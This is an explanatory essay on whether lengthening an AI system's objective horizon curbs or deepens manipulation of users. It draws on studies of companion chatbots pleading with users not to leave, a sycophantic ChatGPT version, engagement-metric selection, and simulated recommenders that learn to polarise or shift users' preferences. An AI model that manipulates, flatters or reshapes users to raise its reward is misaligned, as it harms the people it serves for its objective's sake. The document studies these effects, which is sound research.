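# Does lengthening an AI system's objective horizon reduce manipulation or deepen it?

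## What an objective horizon is, and what counts as manipulation

Firms train and select chatbots, recommendation feeds and other commercial AI systems to increase some quantity, usually computed from what users do. This quantity is the system's objective, and the objective horizon is how far into the future it counts outcomes. The horizon may be as short as the next click or as long as a customer's whole relationship with the firm. Researchers and companies disagree about whether a longer horizon protects users. Some expect it to, because people leave a product that treats them badly. Others expect a system with more time to influence people more, sometimes by manipulating them.

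Companion chatbots, which firms market as friends or partners, offer a simple example. When a lonely user says it is time to go, the chatbot might wish them a calm and peaceful day, or it might answer, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested both replies, and four other manipulative ones, on 1,161 people at the end of a 15-minute chat. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after the plain farewell and 42 seconds after the plea.

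The plea is the better reply if the firm judges replies by the length of this chat, but it's unclear which reply is better if the firm judges them by whether the user is still subscribed in a year. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that tactics of this kind raised people's stated intention to abandon the app, and that needy or coercive language raised it most. But people may not act on that intention, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months may feel bound to it in a way that a paid participant does not after fifteen minutes.

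### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually expresses the horizon through a discount factor, written γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 by which the objective multiplies each further period's reward. The standard formula, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

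where R is the reward at each step and G is the total that training tries to maximise from step t onward. Take a step to be a day and let every day bring a reward of 1. With γ = 0 the total is 1, because only the immediate reward counts; a system with this objective is myopic. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100. In general it comes to 1/(1−γ), a quantity for which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual name, the effective horizon. It is a scale and not a cut-off. At γ = 0.9 about a third of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth day.

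Another reading, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) shows that the average wait until the end is then 1/(1−γ) steps. This reading suits subscriptions well. A service that loses 5% of its customers each month (its churn) has a monthly γ of 0.95 and an effective horizon of 20 months. The horizon depends as much on the length of a step as on γ. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of a hundred replies if each step is a reply, and more than eight years if each step is a month.

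Some invented figures for the goodbye example show the effect of the discount factor. In this example, the plea adds ten minutes of chat tonight. It might also put the user off and shorten the chat on every later day by half a minute, or draw the user in and lengthen it by the same amount.

| Daily γ | Effective horizon | Weight on a minute 30 days from now | Net minutes if the plea puts the user off | Net minutes if it draws the user in |
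|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.04 | +5.5 | +14.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.74 | −39.5 | +59.5 |

Judged by the system's objective, a longer horizon makes the plea a bad reply if the user recoils from it and a far better one if the user gets attached. The discount factor γ doesn't determine which kind of user the system is talking to.

### Where a commercial system gets its horizon

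A deployed product rarely has a single discount factor γ. Its horizon depends on the reward used in training, the metric a product team uses to choose between versions, and the business target that both are meant to serve. These can cover very different lengths of time.

Meta trained its chat model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over a shorter horizon than it used to choose between versions of the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training on single replies. The model gets a fixed piece of conversation, writes the next message, and receives a score for that message alone. A separate model, which predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes, helped to pick training examples, so the horizon in training was minutes at most. Meta then ran week-long A/B tests, which randomly assigned some users to a new version and others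 to the current one, and compared how regularly people engaged and, among those who engaged at all, how much. The team also tested training recipes this way and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it yielded better engagement, so a one-week metric shaped a model whose own reward covered only the next message. These tests do not measure long-run retention, the share of customers who stay or come back after a given time.

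OpenAI has chosen between models using measures that extend beyond a single response. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training rates individual responses, and that small A/B tests then look at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In the tests, users preferred one candidate version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI released that version although some expert testers thought it felt off, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A memo from that October set a business target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

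None of this requires planning inside the model. If several versions differ by chance in how often their replies bring people back, and the firm keeps the version that does so most often, it has selected for return visits, whatever the training reward was.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the effect in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They trained agents with γ = 0 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent played against its own past self, so defecting increased its immediate reward and cooperating increased only its later reward. A truly myopic agent should always defect, and ordinary learners did. When the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, cooperation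 could become common. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

Product testing is only loosely analogous to Krueger and colleagues' training loop. The loop repeatedly copied and altered the learners within one training run, while a product team compares a handful of finished versions, so each test exerts much weaker pressure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, nonetheless suspect that years of retraining and tuning could push systems toward whatever long-run strategies raise profits. They don't support this with measurements from a deployed system.

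### How far ahead, and of what

The horizon determines how far into the future outcomes count toward an objective, but not which outcomes count. A firm can add up clicks, payments, return visits or (if it can be measured) the user's wellbeing, over an evening or over a year. Customer lifetime value, which many firms use to decide how much a customer is worth keeping, is a discounted sum of expected profit.

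Firms often change the length of the horizon and the quantity they optimize at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what either change did. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Moving from minutes of use to monthly return lengthens the horizon but also changes the quantity. If users fared better afterwards, either change could be the reason.

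Nearly all of these quantities are proxies, which a firm can record in place of something it cannot. A proxy tends to stop tracking its target once a system optimises hard for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Meta's twelfth version is an example. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, however, these single-reply scores no longer predicted engagement over a week, as its depth fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed.

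Looking further ahead can expose that sort of failure, but it does much less to close the gap between engagement and what is good for the user. Someone who is still subscribed a year after the chatbot begged them to stay may value the service. They may also have stayed through inertia, because they forgot the payment or never got round to cancelling, or they may be dependent, meaning that they find it hard to stop and the use harms them. The billing record looks the same in every case, and a longer record does not help to tell them apart. Most of the disagreement about long horizons is over how common each case is.

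### Manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues sort existing proposals by four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), each of which has problems.

An incentive exists where influencing people raises the reward that a system receives in training. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this exact. Let θ stand for a person's state of mind at each step (preferences, beliefs, emotions), and compare the system's best policies with a policy of doing nothing. The objective carries an influence incentive if

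$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal policy } \pi^*$$

In words, every policy that maximises the objective changes how the person's mind develops, compared with leaving them alone. The definition doesn't specify whether the change is good, so a program designed to teach mathematics meets it. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because a system may never discover the strategy that would maximise its objective. And a chatbot can manipulate people without any incentive to do so, by imitating the novels and web pages it learned to write from.

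Intent would distinguish a system that reliably influences people from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 review counts a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. Researchers have no settled way to establish this for a language model, because they cannot simply read its internal model of the world. The criterion also fits poorly when behaviour is selected by A/B testing. A pleading goodbye message may be kept because it worked on last month's users, even though neither the model nor any employee planned it that way.

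Many authors treat covertness as central to manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest argument. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way, classing influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail among its ordinary examples, and the victim of a guilt trip usually notices it. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical essay, argues that counterexamples have seriously undermined accounts based on hidden influence, as well as those based on bypassing reason.

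The chatbot's plea is a borderline case because the user can see the request but not the reason for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists retaining the user among the hidden aims that can lie behind a stated aim of helping. The plea counts as manipulation if a hidden purpose is enough to make it covert, but it is closer to harassment if the pressure itself must be hidden.

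*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason as harmful, whatever follows. Carroll and colleagues are less sure that it always is. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they object are exploiting inertia, and many people approve. Measuring harm also requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed, the alternative might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all, and the measured harm may depend on which is chosen. The goodbye is an unusually easy case because the polite farewell is the obvious comparison.

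For questions about the objective horizon, the most useful definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment and serves the influencer's objective. This definition doesn't require proof of intent, which would be impossible to establish for behavior selected because it improved a metric. It includes open guilt trips, which exploit a person's judgment without bypassing it. It also leaves out harm, so we can still ask whether manipulated people end up worse off, and whether those who are worse off stop using the system.

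### Vulnerability

Some people are easier to manipulate than others, and everyone is easier to manipulate at certain moments. Lasting vulnerability comes from traits such as age, illness or temperament. In a study with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that people with a stronger tendency toward attachment in relationships were more likely to suffer negative effects from using ChatGPT.

Anyone can be in a vulnerable situation. De Freitas and colleagues describe the attempt to leave as "a moment of high vulnerability", and their transcripts suggest that ordinary politeness is enough to keep people in the conversation. Of the people who replied to a chatbot's manipulative farewell message, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than two fifths answered politely, some of them reassuring the software. A firm has little control over its customers' temperaments, but it decides what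 its chatbot sends when they say goodbye.

Heavy use is hard to classify as either a trait or a situation. The MIT Media Lab also found that long daily use correlated with worse outcomes, but the correlation does not establish whether the use caused harm or people already in difficulty used the chatbot more. If the use caused the harm, a product can make customers vulnerable who were not vulnerable before. Legal definitions differ in how much of this they cover.

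### Three views of the horizon

Those who favour longer horizons argue that mistreated users eventually leave, so an objective that counts their departure gives the system a reason to treat them well. OpenAI's assurance to users that "Our goals are aligned with yours" relies on this reasoning. Opponents argue that a myopic system is safer, because a longer horizon gives a system time to change what users want and rewards it for doing so. A third view is that changing the horizon removes some kinds of manipulation but creates incentives for others, so designers should change what the objective counts instead. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper supplies much of the theory for this view.

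## The case that longer horizons protect users

Economists worked out the argument for longer horizons decades before anyone applied it to AI. A restaurant risks losing years of business if it overcharges a regular, but not if it overcharges a tourist who will never return. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler used this reasoning to explain why firms keep promises about quality that no court would enforce: the profit from future sales exceeds what they could gain by cheating once. Carl Shapiro added, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), that a new firm has to invest in its reputation by selling good products cheaply until customers trust it. It earns the money back later by charging more, but loses the investment if it cheats.

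### The repeat-dealing condition

Suppose a firm can gain g once by exploiting a customer who otherwise brings in a margin of m every period. With probability p the customer notices and leaves, and the firm then loses m in every later period. The discounted value of those losses is mγ + mγ² + …, which comes to mγ/(1−γ). The firm does better by leaving the customer alone if

$$p \times m \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \geq g$$

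With m = 10, g = 30 and γ = 0.9, if every exploited customer leaves, the firm gives up 90 to gain 30, so exploitation doesn't pay. If only one in five leaves, the expected loss is 18 and exploitation is profitable. The same inequality applies to a firm that exploits the customer in every period, gaining g and running the risk p each time.

Rearranging the condition gives the shortest effective horizon at which restraint pays:

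$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \geq 1 + \frac{g}{p \times m}$$

With the same m and g, the required horizon is 4 periods if every exploited customer leaves, 16 if one in five does, and 151 if one in fifty does. A myopic system never has a reason for restraint, but as long as p is above zero, a long enough horizon provides one. This is the core of the case for looking further ahead. In practice, the required horizon may be unattainable. A service with 5% monthly churn has a 20-month horizon, which is long enough if one in five exploited customers leaves but far too short if one in fifty does.

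The probability p depends on whether customers notice the harm and whether they can leave. If half of them notice and 40% of those leave, p is 0.2. Someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and someone whose friends are all on one social network may be unable to leave it. A longer horizon makes each departure cost the firm more, but it doesn't make departures more likely. The formula also assumes that exploitation never makes a customer more profitable, which is false if the user in the goodbye example becomes attached to the chatbot.

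OpenAI applies the argument to ChatGPT in its August 2025 post assuring users that its goals align with theirs. It reasons that people whom ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". The company treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, but adds that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The argument has some merit. Under a flat subscription, a longer chat uses more computing time and brings in no extra revenue, so the firm has less reason to prolong chats than one that sells advertising by the minute.

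The argument that longer horizons protect users works best for mistakes that users discover. Someone who gets the wrong flight time from ChatGPT finds out at the airport. The argument works less well for flattery, since people came back more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI writes that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, as opposed to whether people liked an answer in the moment.

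### What Google learned from bad ads

Google's search advertising is the best-documented case of a firm acting on this reasoning. People who click on a misleading ad become less inclined to click on the next one, an effect Google calls blindness. Blindness costs Google future revenue, but it takes weeks to appear, so a short A/B test misses it.

Even a long test can hide the slow change in people's attitude to ads. A group that sees more ads will click more simply because there are more to click, and that immediate effect is much larger. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, described two ways around the problem. In one, Google showed a group the changed ads for about three months, then showed that group and the comparison group identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. In the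 other, Google also showed the changed ads to a new random set of users each day and compared them with users who had seen those ads all along, which let the team measure the learning as it happened.

Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) examined ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. They found that people's willingness to click drifted toward a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. They traced the drift to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to count this long-term effect. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues reported that both users and the business benefited.

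Internal slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google give the auction's formula:

$$\text{long-term value} = \text{bid} \times \text{predicted click rate} - \beta$$

where β is the blindness cost of showing the ad. To take invented figures, an advertiser who bids $2 for a click on an ad with a 1% click rate offers Google 2 cents in expectation. If showing the ad costs 3 cents in future clicks, Google does better to leave the space empty. The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which drastically reduced the number of ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first and recovered it after several months, and people also began to search slightly more, by about 0.4%.

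These experiments measured clicks, searches and revenue. Google's staff reasonably regarded changes in clicking as a measure of quality that came directly from users, but clicking doesn't measure whether users were better off. Google also reduced the number of ads by raising the minimum that an advertiser had to pay, which according to the slides pushed up prices, so some of the recovery in revenue may have come from higher prices rather than users' renewed trust.

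Search ads also meet both repeat-dealing conditions unusually well. A person who clicks on a bad ad usually discovers it within seconds, and can punish Google by ignoring the next ad without giving up the search engine. Leaving a whole service is a bigger step, though some people do leave or cut back. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments covering 10 million people on Yahoo's front page. Those who saw intrusive ads generated up to 6% less traffic, and the reduction lasted more than sixty days.

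The reaction seems weaker on social networks. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two field experiments on Facebook and Instagram and finds that people's use responds little to the number of ads, even though ads are the main thing users accept in exchange for the service. An objective that counts departures gets little signal when so few people leave. But short tests may understate the response. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

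### Clickbait and notifications

People click on clickbait before they find out what is behind the headline, so a system that counts only clicks will promote it. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The new measure extended the horizon by only a few minutes, from the click to the end of the video, and it also changed what was counted, so the rise in retention can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

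Other tests kept roughly the same measure but ran longer. The table lists cases that Cunningham et al. and Sigerson et al. collected from several companies.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
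| Bing deliberately makes search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People come back less often |
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Pinterest adds badges that alert people to new material | Daily users up 7% | Daily users still up, by 2.5% |

In the first four cases, a firm that looked only at the early result could have chosen the version that people liked less. This is especially clear in Bing's test, where worse results made people search harder, which would have looked like success on a naive measure of activity. The badge's effect, by contrast, shrank but never reversed, so a firm with a long horizon would keep the badge whether or not people welcomed the interruption.

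Facebook's notification test, unusually, also recorded how people felt. The company's analysts suspected that satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the test going for a year. According to their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the early loss of visits slowly reversed, and both use and satisfaction ended up higher. Facebook's sister app Instagram has since reduced its notifications too. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, when it sent only those likely to change what a person did. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further cut from penalising repetitive notifications, after which people clicked on a larger share of those they received. Neither Instagram result establishes that people were more satisfied.

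The other tests in the table measured only continued use, partly for practical reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

Reversals like these are also rare. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that a change's short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision in 95% of them. The main exceptions the experts named were changes to content quality, pricing tests, and games that take so much money from players that they quit.

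That list gives some support to defenders of longer horizons, who expect a longer horizon to catch clickbait and overcharging. Two months may also be too short for the comparison. Facebook's notification test took a year to show a benefit, so the company would probably have ended it after a two-month review. Most companies typically run tests for between three days and three months and then extrapolate, so a firm can sincerely pursue long-term retention while making nearly every decision on a few weeks of data.

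But reversals could also be rare because some changes treat people badly in ways they never notice. A test would show no reversal then, just as when a change treats people well.

### Spotify's sixty-day horizon

Spotify went further than testing for longer and built the longer horizon into the system that chooses recommendations. Its earlier system recommended whichever podcast a person was most likely to start playing. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, replaced that with a score that also counts what happens over the next sixty days:

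$$\text{score} = P(\text{listens now}) \times (1 + \text{expected days of return})$$

Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 20% chance of a first listen, but people who try it return on only one later day. Its score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A history podcast with a 10% chance and eight days of return scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The old system would recommend the interview show and the new one the history podcast. (The figures are invented.)

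Sixty days was a long horizon by the field's standards. Maystre and colleagues cite earlier recommendation systems that made one recommendation per step and used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. Their effective horizons were therefore fewer than two recommendations and ten recommendations, respectively.

In the first test, users in twelve countries each received one podcast recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify followed their listening for sixty days. The old and new systems often picked the same show, so the results cover the 63% of users for whom the choice of system could make a difference. Fewer of these users tried the show the new system recommended, but they spent 81% more minutes with it on average over the sixty days. The median rose by a similar proportion, so a few very heavy listeners don't explain the result.

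A second test applied the new score to a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, people were spending 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts overall. This is much smaller than 81%, but it is a better measure of how much people's habits changed because it covers all podcast listening, not just one recommended show. The gain built up over many weeks, so an early measurement would have badly underestimated it.

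Meta obtained a similar result in a system that handles billions of recommendations a day. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system that adds a prediction of long-term engagement to each recommendation's value. In an A/B test, it beat the existing system on long-term engagement.

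Both companies measured use, not welfare. Maystre and colleagues write about long-term satisfaction, but they recorded listening. People who return to a podcast for two months plausibly enjoy it, and there is little reason to think that Spotify manipulated anyone, partly because its system could only choose among podcasts that other people had made. It could not compose one that was hard to stop listening to. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the podcast result is weaker evidence about chatbots than the size of the effect suggests.

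### Judging advice after its consequences

Developers can also lengthen the horizon when they train language models. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind that raters prefer. The raters usually judge a reply as soon as they read it. If the reply is advice, they have to guess how well it will turn out, and the reply can influence their guess. For example, if a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has the resolution a customer wants, and the customer rates the assistant before using the television, the rating will be good.

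Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RLHS* that raters judge an assistant's advice only after seeing its simulated consequences. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about a product, so exaggeration no longer raises the score.

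Liang and colleagues also worked out how much hindsight is enough. Let N be the number of later steps that the rater sees, and let r be the user's reward at each step. When the rater compares two assistants, the part of the difference that lies beyond those steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight, and less than 0.05 with fifty. This discount factor applies to the user's rewards, whereas the one in the repeat-dealing condition applied to the firm's profits.

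To test the method, the researchers trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a user had a requirement and chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

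Ordinary feedback made Llama-2-7B steadily more popular with users but less useful to them. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its users' average score fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but the score rose to 0.18. The score was still positive, at 0.12, when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately.

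A larger language model simulated all of these users and raters. The researchers then tested two of the trained assistants with 200 people, who made hypothetical purchases, rated the assistant, learned whether the product met their requirement, and rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
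| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| User's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could keep or return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for the argument about horizons. People could not tell the two assistants apart just after talking to them, and a firm choosing between them on immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the one that misled its users.

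This experiment comes closest of those here to measuring user welfare, because it records whether people got what they needed. It also doesn't depend on either repeat-dealing condition, since the rater learns about the harm without having to discover it, and bad advice lowers the assistant's score even if the user never leaves. But the horizon ends soon after the purchase, and the user's requirement is fixed in advance, so the assistant can mislead people about a television but has no opportunity to change what they want from one.

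The improvement required a different objective as well as a longer horizon. Liang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for outcomes that were good for the user. If they had instead shown raters a simulation of the shop's revenue over the following year, the horizon would have been longer still, but the assistant might have learned to recommend the most expensive television that customers wouldn't bother to return.

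Simulated outcomes are only as good as the model that produces them, and one remedy is to wait for real ones. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method that trains models to forecast events whose results are already known. The model is given only information available before a cutoff date, and its reward depends on what happened afterwards. The method has so far been used to improve forecasting, not to protect users, and it needs questions with a clear answer by a given date. Whether a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot was good for someone has no such answer, unlike whether a television has the right resolution.

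## The case that longer horizons give systems reason to change their users

People's tastes, opinions and habits respond to what a product shows them, although the repeat-dealing argument treats what customers want as fixed. Some tastes are also more profitable to serve than others. A system whose objective counts the next thousand clicks may therefore do best by changing a person first and then serving the changed person, which would gain it nothing if only the next click counted.

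### How influence pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the mechanism as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designers of a news feed intend a short route: the system recommends an article, the user clicks on it, and the click earns a reward. But reading the article may also change the user's opinions, which opens a longer route:

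$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{later reward}$$

The system never observes users' opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice likes politics and Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A system could get more clicks by getting Bob interested in politics, even if it has no explicit model of anyone's interests.

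Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a system as tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

The horizon determines whether the longer route is worth taking. Suppose that influencing a user costs the system c in reward now, because it has to show something the user likes less, and then raises the reward by d in every later period. Influence pays if

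$$d \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c$$

With c = 1 and d = 0.05, influence is worthwhile once the effective horizon exceeds 21 periods. For a myopic system the left-hand side is zero, so influence is never worthwhile if c is positive. The factor γ/(1−γ) also appears in the repeat-dealing condition, where it multiplies the profit lost when a customer leaves. Lengthening the horizon therefore increases the loss from driving people away and the gain from changing them by the same factor. It also allows influence that takes many steps, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024.

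A myopic system can still change its users. It may strengthen someone's interest in conspiracy theories simply because each video gets a click. But it has no reason to accept a worse result now to change users.

### Keeping the readers who are easiest to predict

A news site can get better at predicting clicks by modeling its readers more accurately or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues built both possibilities into a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network picks the article it predicts the reader will click. Readers grow more interested in whatever topic they see at the top of the page, and those who like what they see come back more often. The network is scored only on how well it predicts the current click.

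Krueger and colleagues ran twenty trials, each with twenty recommenders, with and without the outer loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. The loop sped up the drift in readers' interests, made the recommenders accurate sooner, and changed the mix of readers faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the loop caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that stronger systems can act on an incentive that weaker ones do not.

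Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would never learn to act on it, however long it trained. A myopic objective may not hide an incentive, even without the outer loop. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier, and the algorithm credited the current move instead of the earlier one. This required specially chosen starting conditions, without which the agent always defected.

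They also tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefit of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how much the readers changed.

Krueger and colleagues built the readers' drift into the simulation, and they call it an extremely crude picture of reality. Their experiment is good evidence that selecting for accuracy can favour recommenders that change their readers, if readers can be changed in this way, but it can't establish that real readers can be.

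### Polarising people before serving them

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their simulated recommender a long horizon by setting the discount factor γ to 0.999. It makes thirty recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Each right-wing post the user sees tends to raise the chance of a click on later left-wing posts, up to a ceiling of 75%. The researchers based this backlash on field studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

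Suppose each opposing post raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Opening with seven right-wing posts loses about two clicks but raises that chance to its 75% ceiling, so the whole session brings about 18. The seven posts increase total clicks only if the session runs past 13 recommendations. A myopic system would never show them, because each has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing post.

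The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts until about halfway, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise in the simulation, got posts that matched their tastes from the start. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

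Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a crude one that picks at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly converged on tampering even though a milder policy earned about as much. But it also means that a firm in this simulated world would lose little by ruling tampering out. Both conclusions are slightly weakened because about a third of the random picks come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a myopic recommender for comparison.

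### Making preferences easier to satisfy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared horizons directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, training a myopic recommender (γ = 0) and a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99) on the same simulated users.

The simulation represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. The closer the two are, the more the item engages the user. Users start at around 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. They choose most consistently when their preferences are around 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

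The long-horizon system drove users far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but much less. With a random feed, which the researchers used to approximate how people would change without a recommender, users mostly drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues evaluated these shifts by scoring the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their preferences at the start, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Each figure is a session total, averaged across 1,000 sessions.

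| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%. But judged by users' initial preferences, the content they chose was worth no more than random content, which scores zero on average. A firm that measured only engagement would choose the system that had changed users most.

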